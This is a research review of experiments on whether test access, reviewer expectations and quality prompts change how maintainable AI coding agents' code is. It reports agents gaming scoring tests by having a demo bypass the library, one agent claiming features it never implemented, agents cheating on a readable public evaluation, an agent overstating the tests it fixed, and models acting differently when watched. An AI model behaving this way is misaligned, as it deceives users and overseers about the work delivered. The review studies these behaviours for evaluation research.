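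Success rates can hide other kinds of wasted effort. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, even when a line in the project's instructions was out of date. But some searched a folder that no longer existed, and some ran a test command that tested nothing but was still reported as a success. An agent that relied on that command could break older features without warning.

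### People extending AI-assisted code

Agents made the later changes in all these studies. Borg and colleagues instead tested whether people found AI-assisted code harder to extend. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Everyone worked on a recipe-finding Java web application that the researchers had deliberately written badly.

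In the first phase, participants added a filter for preparation time, some with AI assistants and others without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving, without using AI. The researchers handed over only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, so this experiment also excludes code known to be broken.

| Second-phase result | Built on AI-assisted code | Built on code written without AI |
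|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions | 40 | 35 |
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. CodeHealth was 0.10 points higher when a habitual AI user had written the first solution, a small but statistically significant difference. People who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, but they did not take measurably longer as a result.

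The experiment could have missed a real slowdown. The plan called for at least 128 people in the second phase, but only 75 of the 225 assigned to it submitted valid solutions. The estimated effect of inheriting a habitual AI user's code had a plausible range from 45% less time to 32% more. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are their own estimates. If especially confusing code made some people give up, their difficulties would not appear in those times.

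The tools are also old, since Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025. The most common assistants in the study were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor, and no participant handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent. Participants were also told that the client expected high quality and that the code should be easy to read and maintain. The result is therefore some evidence about developers who use AI when asked for quality, but very little about an agent working alone for a test score.

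### What to call messy

These studies suggest using the word "messy" carefully, because the way code looks doesn't always show how much trouble it will cause. The messy projects in Trivedi and Schmitt's study had many times more SonarQube faults than the clean ones, yet the agent had to read only modestly more on average. The one-line function that dropped line endings looked fine but led to two failed tasks. A reviewer comparing the two by eye would probably have objected to the messy projects rather than the function.

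An evaluator who calls an agent's code messy should therefore also report whether the code passes the tests for all earlier work and how it handles unusual input. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the next programmer faces a few more minutes of reading or a hidden fault. This information also matters for the claim about reviewers and scores, because an agent might write neater code for a reviewer and still introduce as many faults, which would leave the next programmer little better off.

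The comparison should also include starting code that fails its tests. A researcher who tests an agent under two kinds of judging could report the success rate of later changes twice, once for all the starting code and once for only the pairs in which both versions passed their tests. The overall rate shows the total effect of inheriting the agent's work. The rate for passing pairs comes closer to isolating the effect of the code's style, though it leaves out any harm the style did by causing failures.

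### Short tasks and small projects

Most of this evidence comes from small changes to small projects, where messy code should do the least harm. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and a typical developer's change affects 17 lines in one file. The recipe application had about 2,000 lines. An agent can read a whole project of that size before it starts, so it can find every copy of a duplicated rule. In a project a hundred times larger, it has to know what to search for to find those copies.

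Trivedi and Schmitt used larger projects, with about 26,000 to 137,000 lines, and their results suggest that the benefit of clean code depends on the extent of a change. When a task spanned multiple parts of a program, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on clean code. When the work centred on a single complex region, clean code saved no tokens. But each trial was a single task on a fresh copy of the project, so no agent had to build on its own earlier shortcuts.

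CodeThread stops after two steps and SWE-Maintain after three. SWE-Maintain's gap grows from 4.0 to 7.2 points, which suggests that the effect builds up, but two measurements can't show whether it would keep growing. SlopCodeBench follows agents for up to eight stages and finds that code structure steadily worsens, but it has no human-written code at each stage from which agents could attempt the same next step. Adding this comparison would show whether the worsening structure eventually makes agents fail.

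It is also unknown whether agents add more mess when they start from messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt did not run SonarQube on the code after the agents had changed it. If agents copy the style they find, a messy start could make each later change messier, and an extra cost of 7% on one task would understate the extra cost over a year. If they tidy the code as they work, the extra cost could shrink.

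## Letting the agent run the tests that will score it

In *Building to the Test*, released in June 2026, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft let some agents run the scoring tests while they worked and withheld the tests from others. It is the closest published test of the half of the claim about agents judged only by a score. Studies of later changes start with existing code, so they can't show how judging affected the way an agent wrote it.

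### One task under three conditions

The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. The original has about 5,800 lines and uses the web framework React. The agents had to write their version in Angular, a different framework, as a library that programmers could use in their own applications. The task description asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and explicitly ruled out one-piece demonstrations.

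The original code served as the specification, so whatever the React table does counts as correct, including any bugs. The 222 tests open a small demo in a browser, then click, drag and press keys on the table it displays.

The two agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs:

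- No tests. The instructions told the agent to build and test its components and to stop when it believed they were complete and correct.
- Tests with a caution. The agent could run the 222 tests and see their names and results, but not their source. The instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- Tests with a looser prompt. The caution was gone, along with some advice on how to organise the code. The agent was to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

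### Finding out which code the demonstration runs

The demonstration's own code can produce a perfect score by itself, so Ma and colleagues checked four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. Each part has to track something that changes, such as a column's width, and a reusable library should do this for the programmer.

For each part, a script found the relevant code in the library and in the demonstration, then counted the places where the demonstration called the library. The three possible verdicts were that the demonstration used the library's code, that it ran its own copy instead, and that only the demonstration had code for the behaviour.

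This simplified Python example shows the difference between using the library and copying it.

```python
# In the library
def resize(width, change):
    return max(80, width + change)

# A demonstration that uses the library
new_width = library.resize(width, 20)

# A demonstration that runs its own copy
new_width = max(80, width + 20)
```

Both demonstrations widen the column by 20 pixels and never let it shrink below 80, so both pass the same tests. A researcher can tell them apart by making the library's function return the old width. Columns in the first demonstration then stop resizing, while those in the second still resize.

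Ma and colleagues made this kind of change in the GPT-5.5 run described earlier, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. They did the same in a Claude run that had also scored 222, and 12 of the 29 tests failed. The other 17 presumably check things that the disabled function doesn't control, such as how the resize handle looks.

They repeated the check on all 12 parts where the script had found unused library code, and no test result changed. They also disabled three parts where the demonstration did use the library, and tests failed every time. The script's results therefore seem reliable.

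Unused library code creates a maintenance problem as well as a false impression. Because the demonstration doesn't call the library, fixing a sorting bug in one leaves the other unchanged.

### Scores and verdicts

The last column of the table shows how many of the four parts the demonstration copied or the library lacked. Scores are out of 222, and both columns list the three runs in order.

| Agent | Condition | Scores | Parts copied or missing |
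|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests with a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests with a caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, looser prompt | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, each of which failed between 33 and 74 of the tests. The agents had checked their work with small tests of their own, which did not click or drag anything. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided its existing tests were enough. Agents' own tests were similarly weak in *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a program in stages. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests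 for the new feature.

When agents could run the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, the demonstration bypassed part or all of the library. One GPT-5.5 agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet in its closing message it listed sorting, selection and resizing among the features it had implemented.

This problem was rare in keyboard navigation, where 10 of the 11 agent-built demonstrations used the library. The task description asked for navigation as directives, which a programmer attaches to page elements, and for sorting and selection as services, which the demonstration has to call. Ma and colleagues suggest this difference may matter, but they did not test it.

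The GPT-5.5 agent in the twelfth run was the only one that never used the tests. It opened the test tool's help page once, wrote a library without a demonstration and stopped after about nine minutes. Its score of 161 was typical of the runs without tests.

The three Claude runs with a caution are an exception to the general pattern. All had perfect scores and demonstrations that used the library throughout. An agent can evidently run the scoring tests and still give the customer a working library.

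### What the tests did not ask for

Even in those three runs, the agent left out things a maintainer would want. The table compares what the Claude agent delivered with and without the tests.

| Delivered by the Claude agent | Runs without tests | Runs with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Package manifest, the file needed to publish the library | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Its own unit tests | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
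| Strict typing, a compiler setting that catches more mistakes | 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 |

The missing unit tests are probably the most serious of these losses. An agent that already has 222 tests may be less likely to write its own. But those tests belonged to the researchers and did not come with the library, so the next programmer would have had no tests to run after a change.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. Claude set up its project with Angular's own tool in all three runs without tests, but used a different tool in five of the six runs with tests. That choice may partly explain the missing manifests. GPT-5.5 used a tool that turned on strict typing by default, so all nine of its runs had it.

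GPT-5.5 also wrote no unit tests in any of its six runs with the scoring tests available, including the one in which it never used them. In that run, the scoring tests' results cannot have discouraged it from writing its own tests. Perhaps knowing that the scoring tests existed was enough, or perhaps the agent left out more work in that run, which lasted nine minutes.

### Is access to the tests to blame?

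Ma and colleagues conclude that agents given a test suite build what the tests check instead of what the user requested. Every run that used the tests scored higher than every run that didn't, which is strong evidence that running them changed the agents' work. The evidence about bypassed libraries is weaker than the count of seven in 12 makes it appear.

The main difficulty is that the agents without tests delivered no demonstration for the tests to run on. The researchers wrote one for each of those six libraries and made it call the library, so the zeros for those runs don't show what the agents would have done if they had needed to build a demonstration themselves.

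A fairer comparison is how often the library lacked the code altogether, because that doesn't depend on who wrote the demonstration. With tests, the code was missing for eight of 48 parts, spread over three of 12 runs. Seven of those eight came from two GPT-5.5 runs under the looser prompt. Without tests, it was arguably missing for one of 24 parts, because one Claude library had no code for moving around the table with the arrow keys. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on very few runs.

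For the other 12 parts, the library did contain code, but nobody knows how well it worked. It may have been as good as the code that agents wrote without tests. The researchers could have checked by connecting those libraries to their own demonstrations, as they had for the runs without tests. That would have shown whether customers received a worse library or a decent one that the demonstration didn't use.

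Writing demonstrations by hand risks supplying behaviour that the agent's library lacks. The demonstrations for the runs without tests were 1,240 to 3,392 lines long, and an early version of one supplied missing navigation behaviour. When the researchers noticed and removed that behaviour, the score fell from 170 to 148.

The prompts changed along with access to the tests. Both conditions with tests gave the agent a copy of the original table's demonstration pages as well as the test tool. The looser prompt dropped the caution and the advice to keep data that changes in services or similar structures, and it made passing the tests part of the stopping rule. Bypassing occurred in two of six runs with the caution and five of six with the looser prompt. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the prompts made no difference.

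With only three runs for each agent and condition, no single comparison can be convincing. If three of six runs bypass the library, there is a one in ten chance that all three fall under the same prompt, even if the prompt has no effect.

Time spent is another possible explanation. The Claude agent worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the suite between 35 and 114 times. Hours of repairing failures, whatever their source, might lead an agent to start copying behaviour into the demonstration. The run in which the agent ignored the tests doesn't settle this, because it was the shortest of the 12. It also isn't a controlled comparison, because the agent chose not to run the tests.

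The agents' notes give some support to the researchers' interpretation, but they don't reliably match the finished code. One Claude agent wrote about checking what the tests expected to find "the minimum implementation needed", yet its demonstration used the library for all four parts.

The study tests only part of the original claim. Nobody told the agents that only the score counted, and one prompt said nearly the opposite. The agents could see test results but received no reward during the experiment, so the study provides no evidence about the effects of training. It also did not measure complexity or duplication across the code, and no maintainers reviewed it. The evidence covers one task, on which two agents often satisfied a check without properly delivering what the check was meant to represent.

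### When the tests reach the code directly

Most test suites run the code the customer will use, without a separate demonstration program in between. An agent can't bypass the product as it could with such a program, but it can still fit the code too closely to the tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with tests they could run. These visible tests checked each feature separately, while a hidden set combined the same features. In one database task, an agent's program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these pieces did not share the information needed to handle a query that used all three.

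This resembles the bypassed table library, because each behaviour works in the cases the tests cover but the common structure underneath is missing. This kind of fault also makes a program hard to extend. However, Zhao and colleagues did not run agents without visible tests, so they can't show that the tests caused it. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler.

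Several other studies have directly varied agents' access to the tests or scoring program. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole project from a written description, and showing them all the tests raised their scores substantially, though not above 60%. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared systems that could read the scoring program with ones that could not. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original cases but by only 0.009 on cases with new kinds of data. Two of the three systems did slightly worse on the new data with access.

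These studies measure whether the code works, not whether it is easy to change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closer to measuring maintainability by comparing how well agents handle a new request when they build on agents' earlier code and when they build on people's. Making the tests for earlier requests visible raised success by 4 to 5 points on both kinds of code for the two models with clean results, but the gap between agents' code and people's code barely changed.

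That result counts against the idea that agents write less maintainable code whenever they can see tests. But the tests for each new feature stayed hidden throughout, so these agents, unlike those in *Building to the Test*, never had a complete set of scoring tests to work toward.

### Existing studies with part of the right design

A single experiment must vary both the judge and the tests to separate their effects. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this and also measured maintainability, though a few have done part of it.

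In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 30 rounds to improve machine-learning programs and left the answers to a public evaluation where the agents could read them. They varied what users said to the agents. Stronger pressure to raise the score moved the first cheating from about round 20 to round 4, on average. An explicit instruction not to exploit the evaluation reduced the share of runs with cheating from 100% to 8.3%. They did not measure whether the programs were maintainable.

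*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) measured properties of the code, such as its length and its share of comments, but varied only the wording of the request. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an exploratory experiment, asked whether agents write better code if they first write a failing test and then make it pass. It found no clear difference in quality, as judged by Claude Opus. But the agents wrote those tests themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about tests that someone else will use for scoring.

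The nearest design, proposed in *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026), has not yet been carried out. Its eight conditions vary whether the agent has an explicit goal, whether it sees warnings from a code-checking tool, and whether a simulated developer answers its questions or everything it proposes is accepted. The researchers will count code-quality warnings before and after each change. But the scoring tests stay hidden in every condition, and the agent is never told that a maintainer will judge its work.

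### A cleaner experiment

The missing experiment would extend the two-prompt experiment, in which the same agent expects either a maintainer or only a score. Under each prompt, the agent could run the scoring tests in half of the runs and not in the rest, which makes four groups. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose tasks that the agent usually solves without seeing the tests, and use every task in all four groups.
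2. Write two announcements of similar length. One might be "A maintainer will decide whether to merge this change", and the other "An automatic test score alone will decide the result".
3. Describe the test tool in the same neutral words to every agent that can run it.
4. Require the same deliverables from all four groups, with the same model, effort setting and limits on time and tokens.
5. Run the hidden tests on every first draft.
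6. Remove test logs, notes and commit messages, and have two maintainers independently review each working draft without knowing its group.

Neither announcement should ask for readable or well-designed code, because that request could have its own effect. The description of the test tool should also leave out any warning against treating the tests as the goal, since *Building to the Test* varied that warning, among other things, between conditions.

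On easy tasks, nearly every draft should work, so the maintainers' decisions will mostly concern how the code is written. Agents that can run the tests will fix more bugs, so on hard tasks maintainers would reject many of the other agents' drafts simply because they didn't work. Comparing only the drafts that passed would discard most of the work done without tests. On *Building to the Test*'s task, it would discard all six runs done without them.

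If a task requires a library, every agent should also have to supply a demonstration. The researchers should write a second demonstration before the first run and use it to score every library. The task description must therefore fix the names of all the functions a user would call. *Building to the Test* fixed the names of the visible components but left the services to the agents, so most of its hand-written demonstrations needed extra code to fit each library.

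"Access" also needs a precise definition, because seeing a test's source is different from seeing only whether it passed. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a model revised 220 failing patches using tests that it could read. Twenty-two of the revised patches passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. When the model was told only whether its patch had passed, fewer patches passed the visible tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests as well. Showing test names and results without the source, as Ma and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise. The researcher should provide the same form of access throughout.

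The researcher should choose the main outcome before the first run and publish the choice. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) is a small example. Its researchers wrote down three predictions in advance and scored the final programs themselves on data the agents had not used. Here, the main outcome could be the share of working drafts that maintainers would merge, with erosion and bypassed library code as secondary outcomes. Another secondary outcome could be how well other agents can use a library that an agent has designed, which *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) measures. This would not depend on a reviewer's taste.

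If the claim is right, maintainers will accept more drafts from agents that expected a maintainer to review them. If access to the tests lowers acceptance under both announcements, the tests themselves are part of the problem. If it lowers acceptance only when the score alone counts, expecting review protects the code. If an agent writes equally messy code in all four groups, the first half of the claim is wrong for that agent.

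### How many runs it would take

Suppose maintainers would accept 60% of working drafts when the agent expects a maintainer and 40% when it expects only a score. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of drafts needed on each side is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. With these figures,

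n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 95

Each announcement covers two of the four groups, so each group needs about 48 drafts and the whole experiment needs 192. For example, an agent could attempt 24 tasks twice in each group. Comparing agents with and without access to the tests requires no additional drafts.

Smaller effects take far more drafts to detect. Detecting a difference between 55% and 45% would take about 780 drafts. Testing whether the effect of the announcement depends on access to the tests would also take about 780, even if the effect were 20 points larger with access. Any answer to that question from a study with 192 drafts would therefore be tentative.

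The formula assumes that each draft is independent, but two attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so using 48 tasks once in each group would be better than using 24 twice, if the researcher can find enough suitable tasks. Some drafts will also fail the tests. If a fifth do, the researcher needs 240 runs to obtain 192 working drafts. The researcher should report the failure rate for each group in case the announcement affected it.

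Chen and colleagues spent at least $18,600 on 1,326 runs, and Zhao and colleagues spent $38,904 on 2,046, or roughly $14 and $19 a run. At those rates, 240 runs would cost between $3,400 and $4,600, though newer models or longer tasks could cost more. Reviewing each working draft twice would take 384 reviews, slightly more than the 343 patches that METR's four maintainers judged, so the maintainers' time is likely to limit the size of the experiment more than the cost of running the agents.

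## Telling the agent that code quality counts

The first half of the claim is that an agent writes maintainable code when a reviewer will check it. Researchers have mostly tested the simpler question of whether code improves when they ask the agent for quality, or when a program measures the code and shows the agent the result. Neither is the same as expecting a review. Both can change the code considerably, but it is less certain that they make it easier to maintain.

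### Asking in the prompt

Orlanski and colleagues compared three prompts on SlopCodeBench. In the standard prompt, they asked only for a program that solves the specification. In the other two, they also asked for good code. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told agents to keep the code clean, avoid "god functions" and document the code so that it is "easy to pick up". They also listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting, needless error checks and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt repeats most of these instructions and adds four steps: plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct, then refactor it (reorganise the code without changing what it does).

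| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
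| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt lowered erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%, and the plan-first prompt had a smaller effect. So agents can write tidier code than they usually do. But the anti-slop prompt lists some of the faults that the verbosity score is meant to measure, including variables used only once. Part of the improvement may therefore come from agents avoiding the listed faults rather than taking more care in general.

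Although the code started cleaner under the quality prompts, its scores still deteriorated by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have contributed to the decline. From the second checkpoint on, the prompt includes the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below." An agent that obeys this will leave an awkward structure in place and build on it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plan-first prompt has no such line and includes an instruction to refactor at every checkpoint, yet the code written under it still deteriorated.

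The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The share of checkpoints solved fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Most of the loss came from GPT-5.5, which solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the standard prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first. Orlanski and colleagues list only one run for each model and prompt, so some of this loss could be due to chance. The plan-first prompt did slightly better than the standard one on the tests of each checkpoint's main features.

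### When asking again does not help

Asking for quality has less effect on short tasks, at least when the request is not the first. *Beyond Passing Tests* includes an experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models, mostly on single-function tasks. Adding an instruction about quality raised maintainability warnings from a code-checking tool by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines and made the code 9% to 14% longer. Complexity hardly changed, and scores from a language model judge rose by at most 0.14 on a five-point scale.

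However, the prompts without this instruction already named the quality that each task tested, such as readable names or short functions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of repeating the request, and SlopCodeBench is better evidence for the effect of making it at all.

The same experiment is a reason to compare any quality prompt with extra attempts. The models wrote four answers, and a program kept the one with the fewest warnings among those that passed the visible tests. Most of the improvement came from this selection. Adding the quality instruction made maintainability clearly worse in 13 of 16 comparisons and better in none. If an agent spends longer on a task after being asked for quality, its code may improve simply because it tried more versions.

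### Reminders and measurements after every change

An instruction at the start of a long task may lose its influence as the work goes on. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, released in November 2026, Chapados and colleagues sent agents a message after each turn in which they changed code. They compared five conditions:

- No messages.
- A reminder about quality, without any measurements.
- The reminder and a complexity report, which lists the changed functions with complexity above 6 and asks the agent to bring them down to 6 or less.
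- The reminder and a coverage report, which lists the changed functions containing new or edited lines that the project's tests do not run.
- The reminder and both reports.

The reminder tells the agent to review the functions it has just changed "for readability, testability and maintainability". It suggests simplifying nested logic, combining repeated branches and moving separate jobs into well-named functions. It also warns against splitting functions arbitrarily and puts correctness first. Every report comes with this reminder, so comparing results from a report with results from the reminder alone shows what the report adds to general advice.

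The four models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Each had to rebuild 25 Python libraries from their specifications (the Commit0 benchmark), work through 35 of SlopCodeBench's problems, and make 35 updates to existing projects (SWE-EVO). The table shows the change in erosion on SlopCodeBench. A negative number means that erosion fell.

| Model | Effect of the reminder | Erosion with the reminder | Further effect of the complexity report | Further effect of the coverage report |
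|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 | +0.067 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 | +0.056 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 | +0.014 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 | +0.108 |

The reminder alone lowered erosion for all four models. For Haiku, adding the complexity report brought almost no further improvement. If the researchers had compared the full message only with no message, they would have credited the report with Haiku's improvement, which came mostly from the reminder. For the other three models, the report had a much larger effect than the reminder.

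The reminder was less reliable when agents rebuilt libraries. It lowered erosion by 0.078 for Haiku and 0.036 for Luna but had no clear effect on the other two models. The complexity report lowered erosion further for all four, by 0.070 to 0.266. On existing projects the changes were tiny, and the report's effect was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

With the complexity report, erosion also stayed low as the programs grew, averaging at most 0.022 for every model at every SlopCodeBench checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues did not get erosion nearly this low with their prompts, although they tested different models and included test code in their measurements.

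### A number can distract from the advice beside it

The coverage report raised erosion for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna on SlopCodeBench. For Luna, the rise cancelled most of the benefit of the reminder. Haiku's erosion rose slightly, but that could be chance. The extra tests did not raise erosion directly, because the calculation excluded test functions.

The agents did improve what the coverage report measured. When DeepSeek had edited a function the tests only partly covered, coverage of that function later rose 95% of the time with the report and 17% of the time with the reminder alone. Chapados and colleagues don't explain why erosion rose. The agents may have focused on the coverage number and paid less attention to the advice about readable code in the same message.

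Consistent with this, all four models reworked a smaller share of their overly complex functions when they had both reports than when they had only the complexity report. When rebuilding libraries, for example, DeepSeek reworked 36% of them with both reports and 54% with the complexity report alone. Someone who wants maintainable code therefore can't assume that measuring one part of quality will encourage models to improve the rest.

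### Simpler code, or code within the limit?

The near-zero erosion scores mainly show that the agents followed the complexity report. Erosion counts only functions with a complexity above 10, so an agent that keeps every function within the limit of 6 will score zero by definition. On SlopCodeBench, 94% to 97% of the functions that the report flagged ended up within the limit. With the reminder alone, only 4% to 18% of the functions over the limit ended up within it.

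The agents also learned the limit from the report, but not from the reminder. Chapados and colleagues point out that they had no condition in which agents knew the limit but received no measurements. Perhaps one sentence stating the limit would have had much the same effect.

An agent can also meet the limit just by splitting functions, so the researchers recalculated erosion with most of the splitting undone, both in code written with the reports and in code written with the reminder alone. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% of the reduction in erosion remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. On the rebuilt libraries, 3% to 46% remained across the four models, and in most of those comparisons the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

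Because this check also undoes useful splits, the total number of branches is a better guide to whether the logic became simpler. On SlopCodeBench, that total fell by 14% to 21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Verbosity also improved for these three models, although the reports did not mention verbosity. These agents wrote simpler programs, but the improvement was far smaller than the fall in erosion suggests.

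On the rebuilt libraries, Luna's code had 16% fewer branches, while the branch counts for DeepSeek and GLM hardly changed. Those two models mostly split the same logic into smaller functions. That may still help a maintainer, since most of the splits the researchers read looked sensible. However, no maintainers reviewed the code, and the researchers who judged the splits had also designed the reports.

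*Beyond Passing Tests* gives another reason to check with an independent measure. In one condition, a program showed models up to three warnings at a time and kept a revision only if it had fewer warnings and still passed the visible tests. This removed 61% to 64% of the maintainability warnings. But the judge's readability score was lower than with choosing the best of four attempts on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. It was higher than with a single attempt on three of the four. The drop in warnings overstated the improvement, but the code had not generally become worse.

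### The effect on correctness

Chapados and colleagues did not detect an effect of the reports on correctness for any individual model. The table shows the average change across the four models in the percentage of hidden tests passed when both reports were added to the reminder. For SWE-EVO, it shows the average change in the percentage of initially failing tests that the agent fixed.

| Benchmark | Change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
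|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | +3.1 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| SlopCodeBench | −1.7 | −3.6 to +0.1 |
| SWE-EVO | +2.7 | −0.2 to +5.6 |

Giving the agent both reports may slightly lower its scores on SlopCodeBench. In an analysis that combined all the models, the odds of passing a hidden test were 18% lower with both reports than with the reminder alone, a difference that chance would not easily explain. When the researchers counted runs with no final score as failures, the estimated loss grew from 1.7 points to 4.0. There was no sign of a loss with the complexity report alone, where the estimated change was +0.3 points, so any loss may come from having to satisfy two reports at once.

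SlopCodeBench also indirectly tests whether lower erosion makes later changes easier, because agents build on their own code for up to eight checkpoints. Agents that received the complexity report had been extending much less eroded code than the others by the final checkpoint, but they did not pass more tests. Chapados and colleagues suggest that these programs are too small for good structure to help, and that many failures come from misread specifications or missed cases in code that is already simple. Both explanations are plausible, but the benefit to later work is still a prediction.

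Equal correctness would not rule out savings in effort like those Trivedi and Schmitt found on cleaner code. Nobody has run their comparison on code written with and without complexity reports.

### Asking for work that is easier to check

Someone can ask the agent to provide more evidence about its code instead of asking for better code. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested this on ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. The tasks included fixing bugs, adding missing tests, removing duplicated code and updating documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 made 64 attempts in total.

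Some runs began with an ordinary request of the kind a colleague might write. Others began with a "delegation contract", which set out the goal, the files the agent could change, the commands it could run and the criteria for accepting the work. The contract also required a summary, a list of changed files with reasons, the commands and tests the agent had run, and any known limitations. In four further runs, the agent also had to fill in a template with sections for remaining risks and a checklist for the reviewer.

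| Included in the agent's report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract and template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Commands run | 7% | 70% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Three reviewers scored each piece of work without knowing which request had produced it. Their average score for whether the agent supplied enough evidence rose from 3.90 out of 5 with the ordinary request to 4.73 with the contract. The score rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. The work also became slightly less ambiguous. The contract increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%.

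The reviewers were copies of Sonnet 4.6, and Schmalbach did not measure how long a review took. The scoring also favoured the contract, because the reviewers rated whether the agent had supplied evidence that the contract explicitly requested. The result is good evidence that agents supply such information when asked and seldom otherwise, but weaker evidence that a human reviewer would find more faults or finish sooner with it.

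A fuller report gives a reviewer more statements to check against the code. After one of the ordinary requests, an agent reported that it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed the error. The patch itself was correct, so a test score would not have revealed it.

The study shows almost nothing about maintainability. Every attempt passed its hidden checks under every condition, and Schmalbach did not measure the structure of the code. Patches were 45% larger with the contract, mainly because the agents wrote more tests. A maintainer might welcome those tests. Some reviewers marked the work down slightly for going beyond the request, so a contract should say whether extra tests are welcome.

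### What naming a reviewer might add

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they told a coding agent that a person would review its work and then measured how maintainable its code was. Schmalbach's test of a template came close, since the template's "Reviewer checklist" heading implies that somebody will review the work. But the test had only four runs, and its scores concerned the evidence more than the code.

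An automatic report is a poor substitute for the expectation of review. Chapados and colleagues' complexity report lists functions and a limit, so the agent knows what to fix. An agent that expects a maintainer to review its code has to guess what the maintainer will object to, which could include faults that no complexity score detects, such as rewriting a function the project already has. Expecting review might make the agent more careful about everything, or only lead it to write a more polished closing message.

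Evidence from outside programming suggests that language models may respond differently to human and AI reviewers. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) compared messages that models wrote under human observation with messages they wrote under an AI auditor, keeping the description of the monitoring the same. The variety of their vocabulary changed 2.7 percentage points less under the AI auditor than under strict human observation. Word choice is very different from code quality, so this finding can't predict the result for code, but it is a reason to run the experiment.

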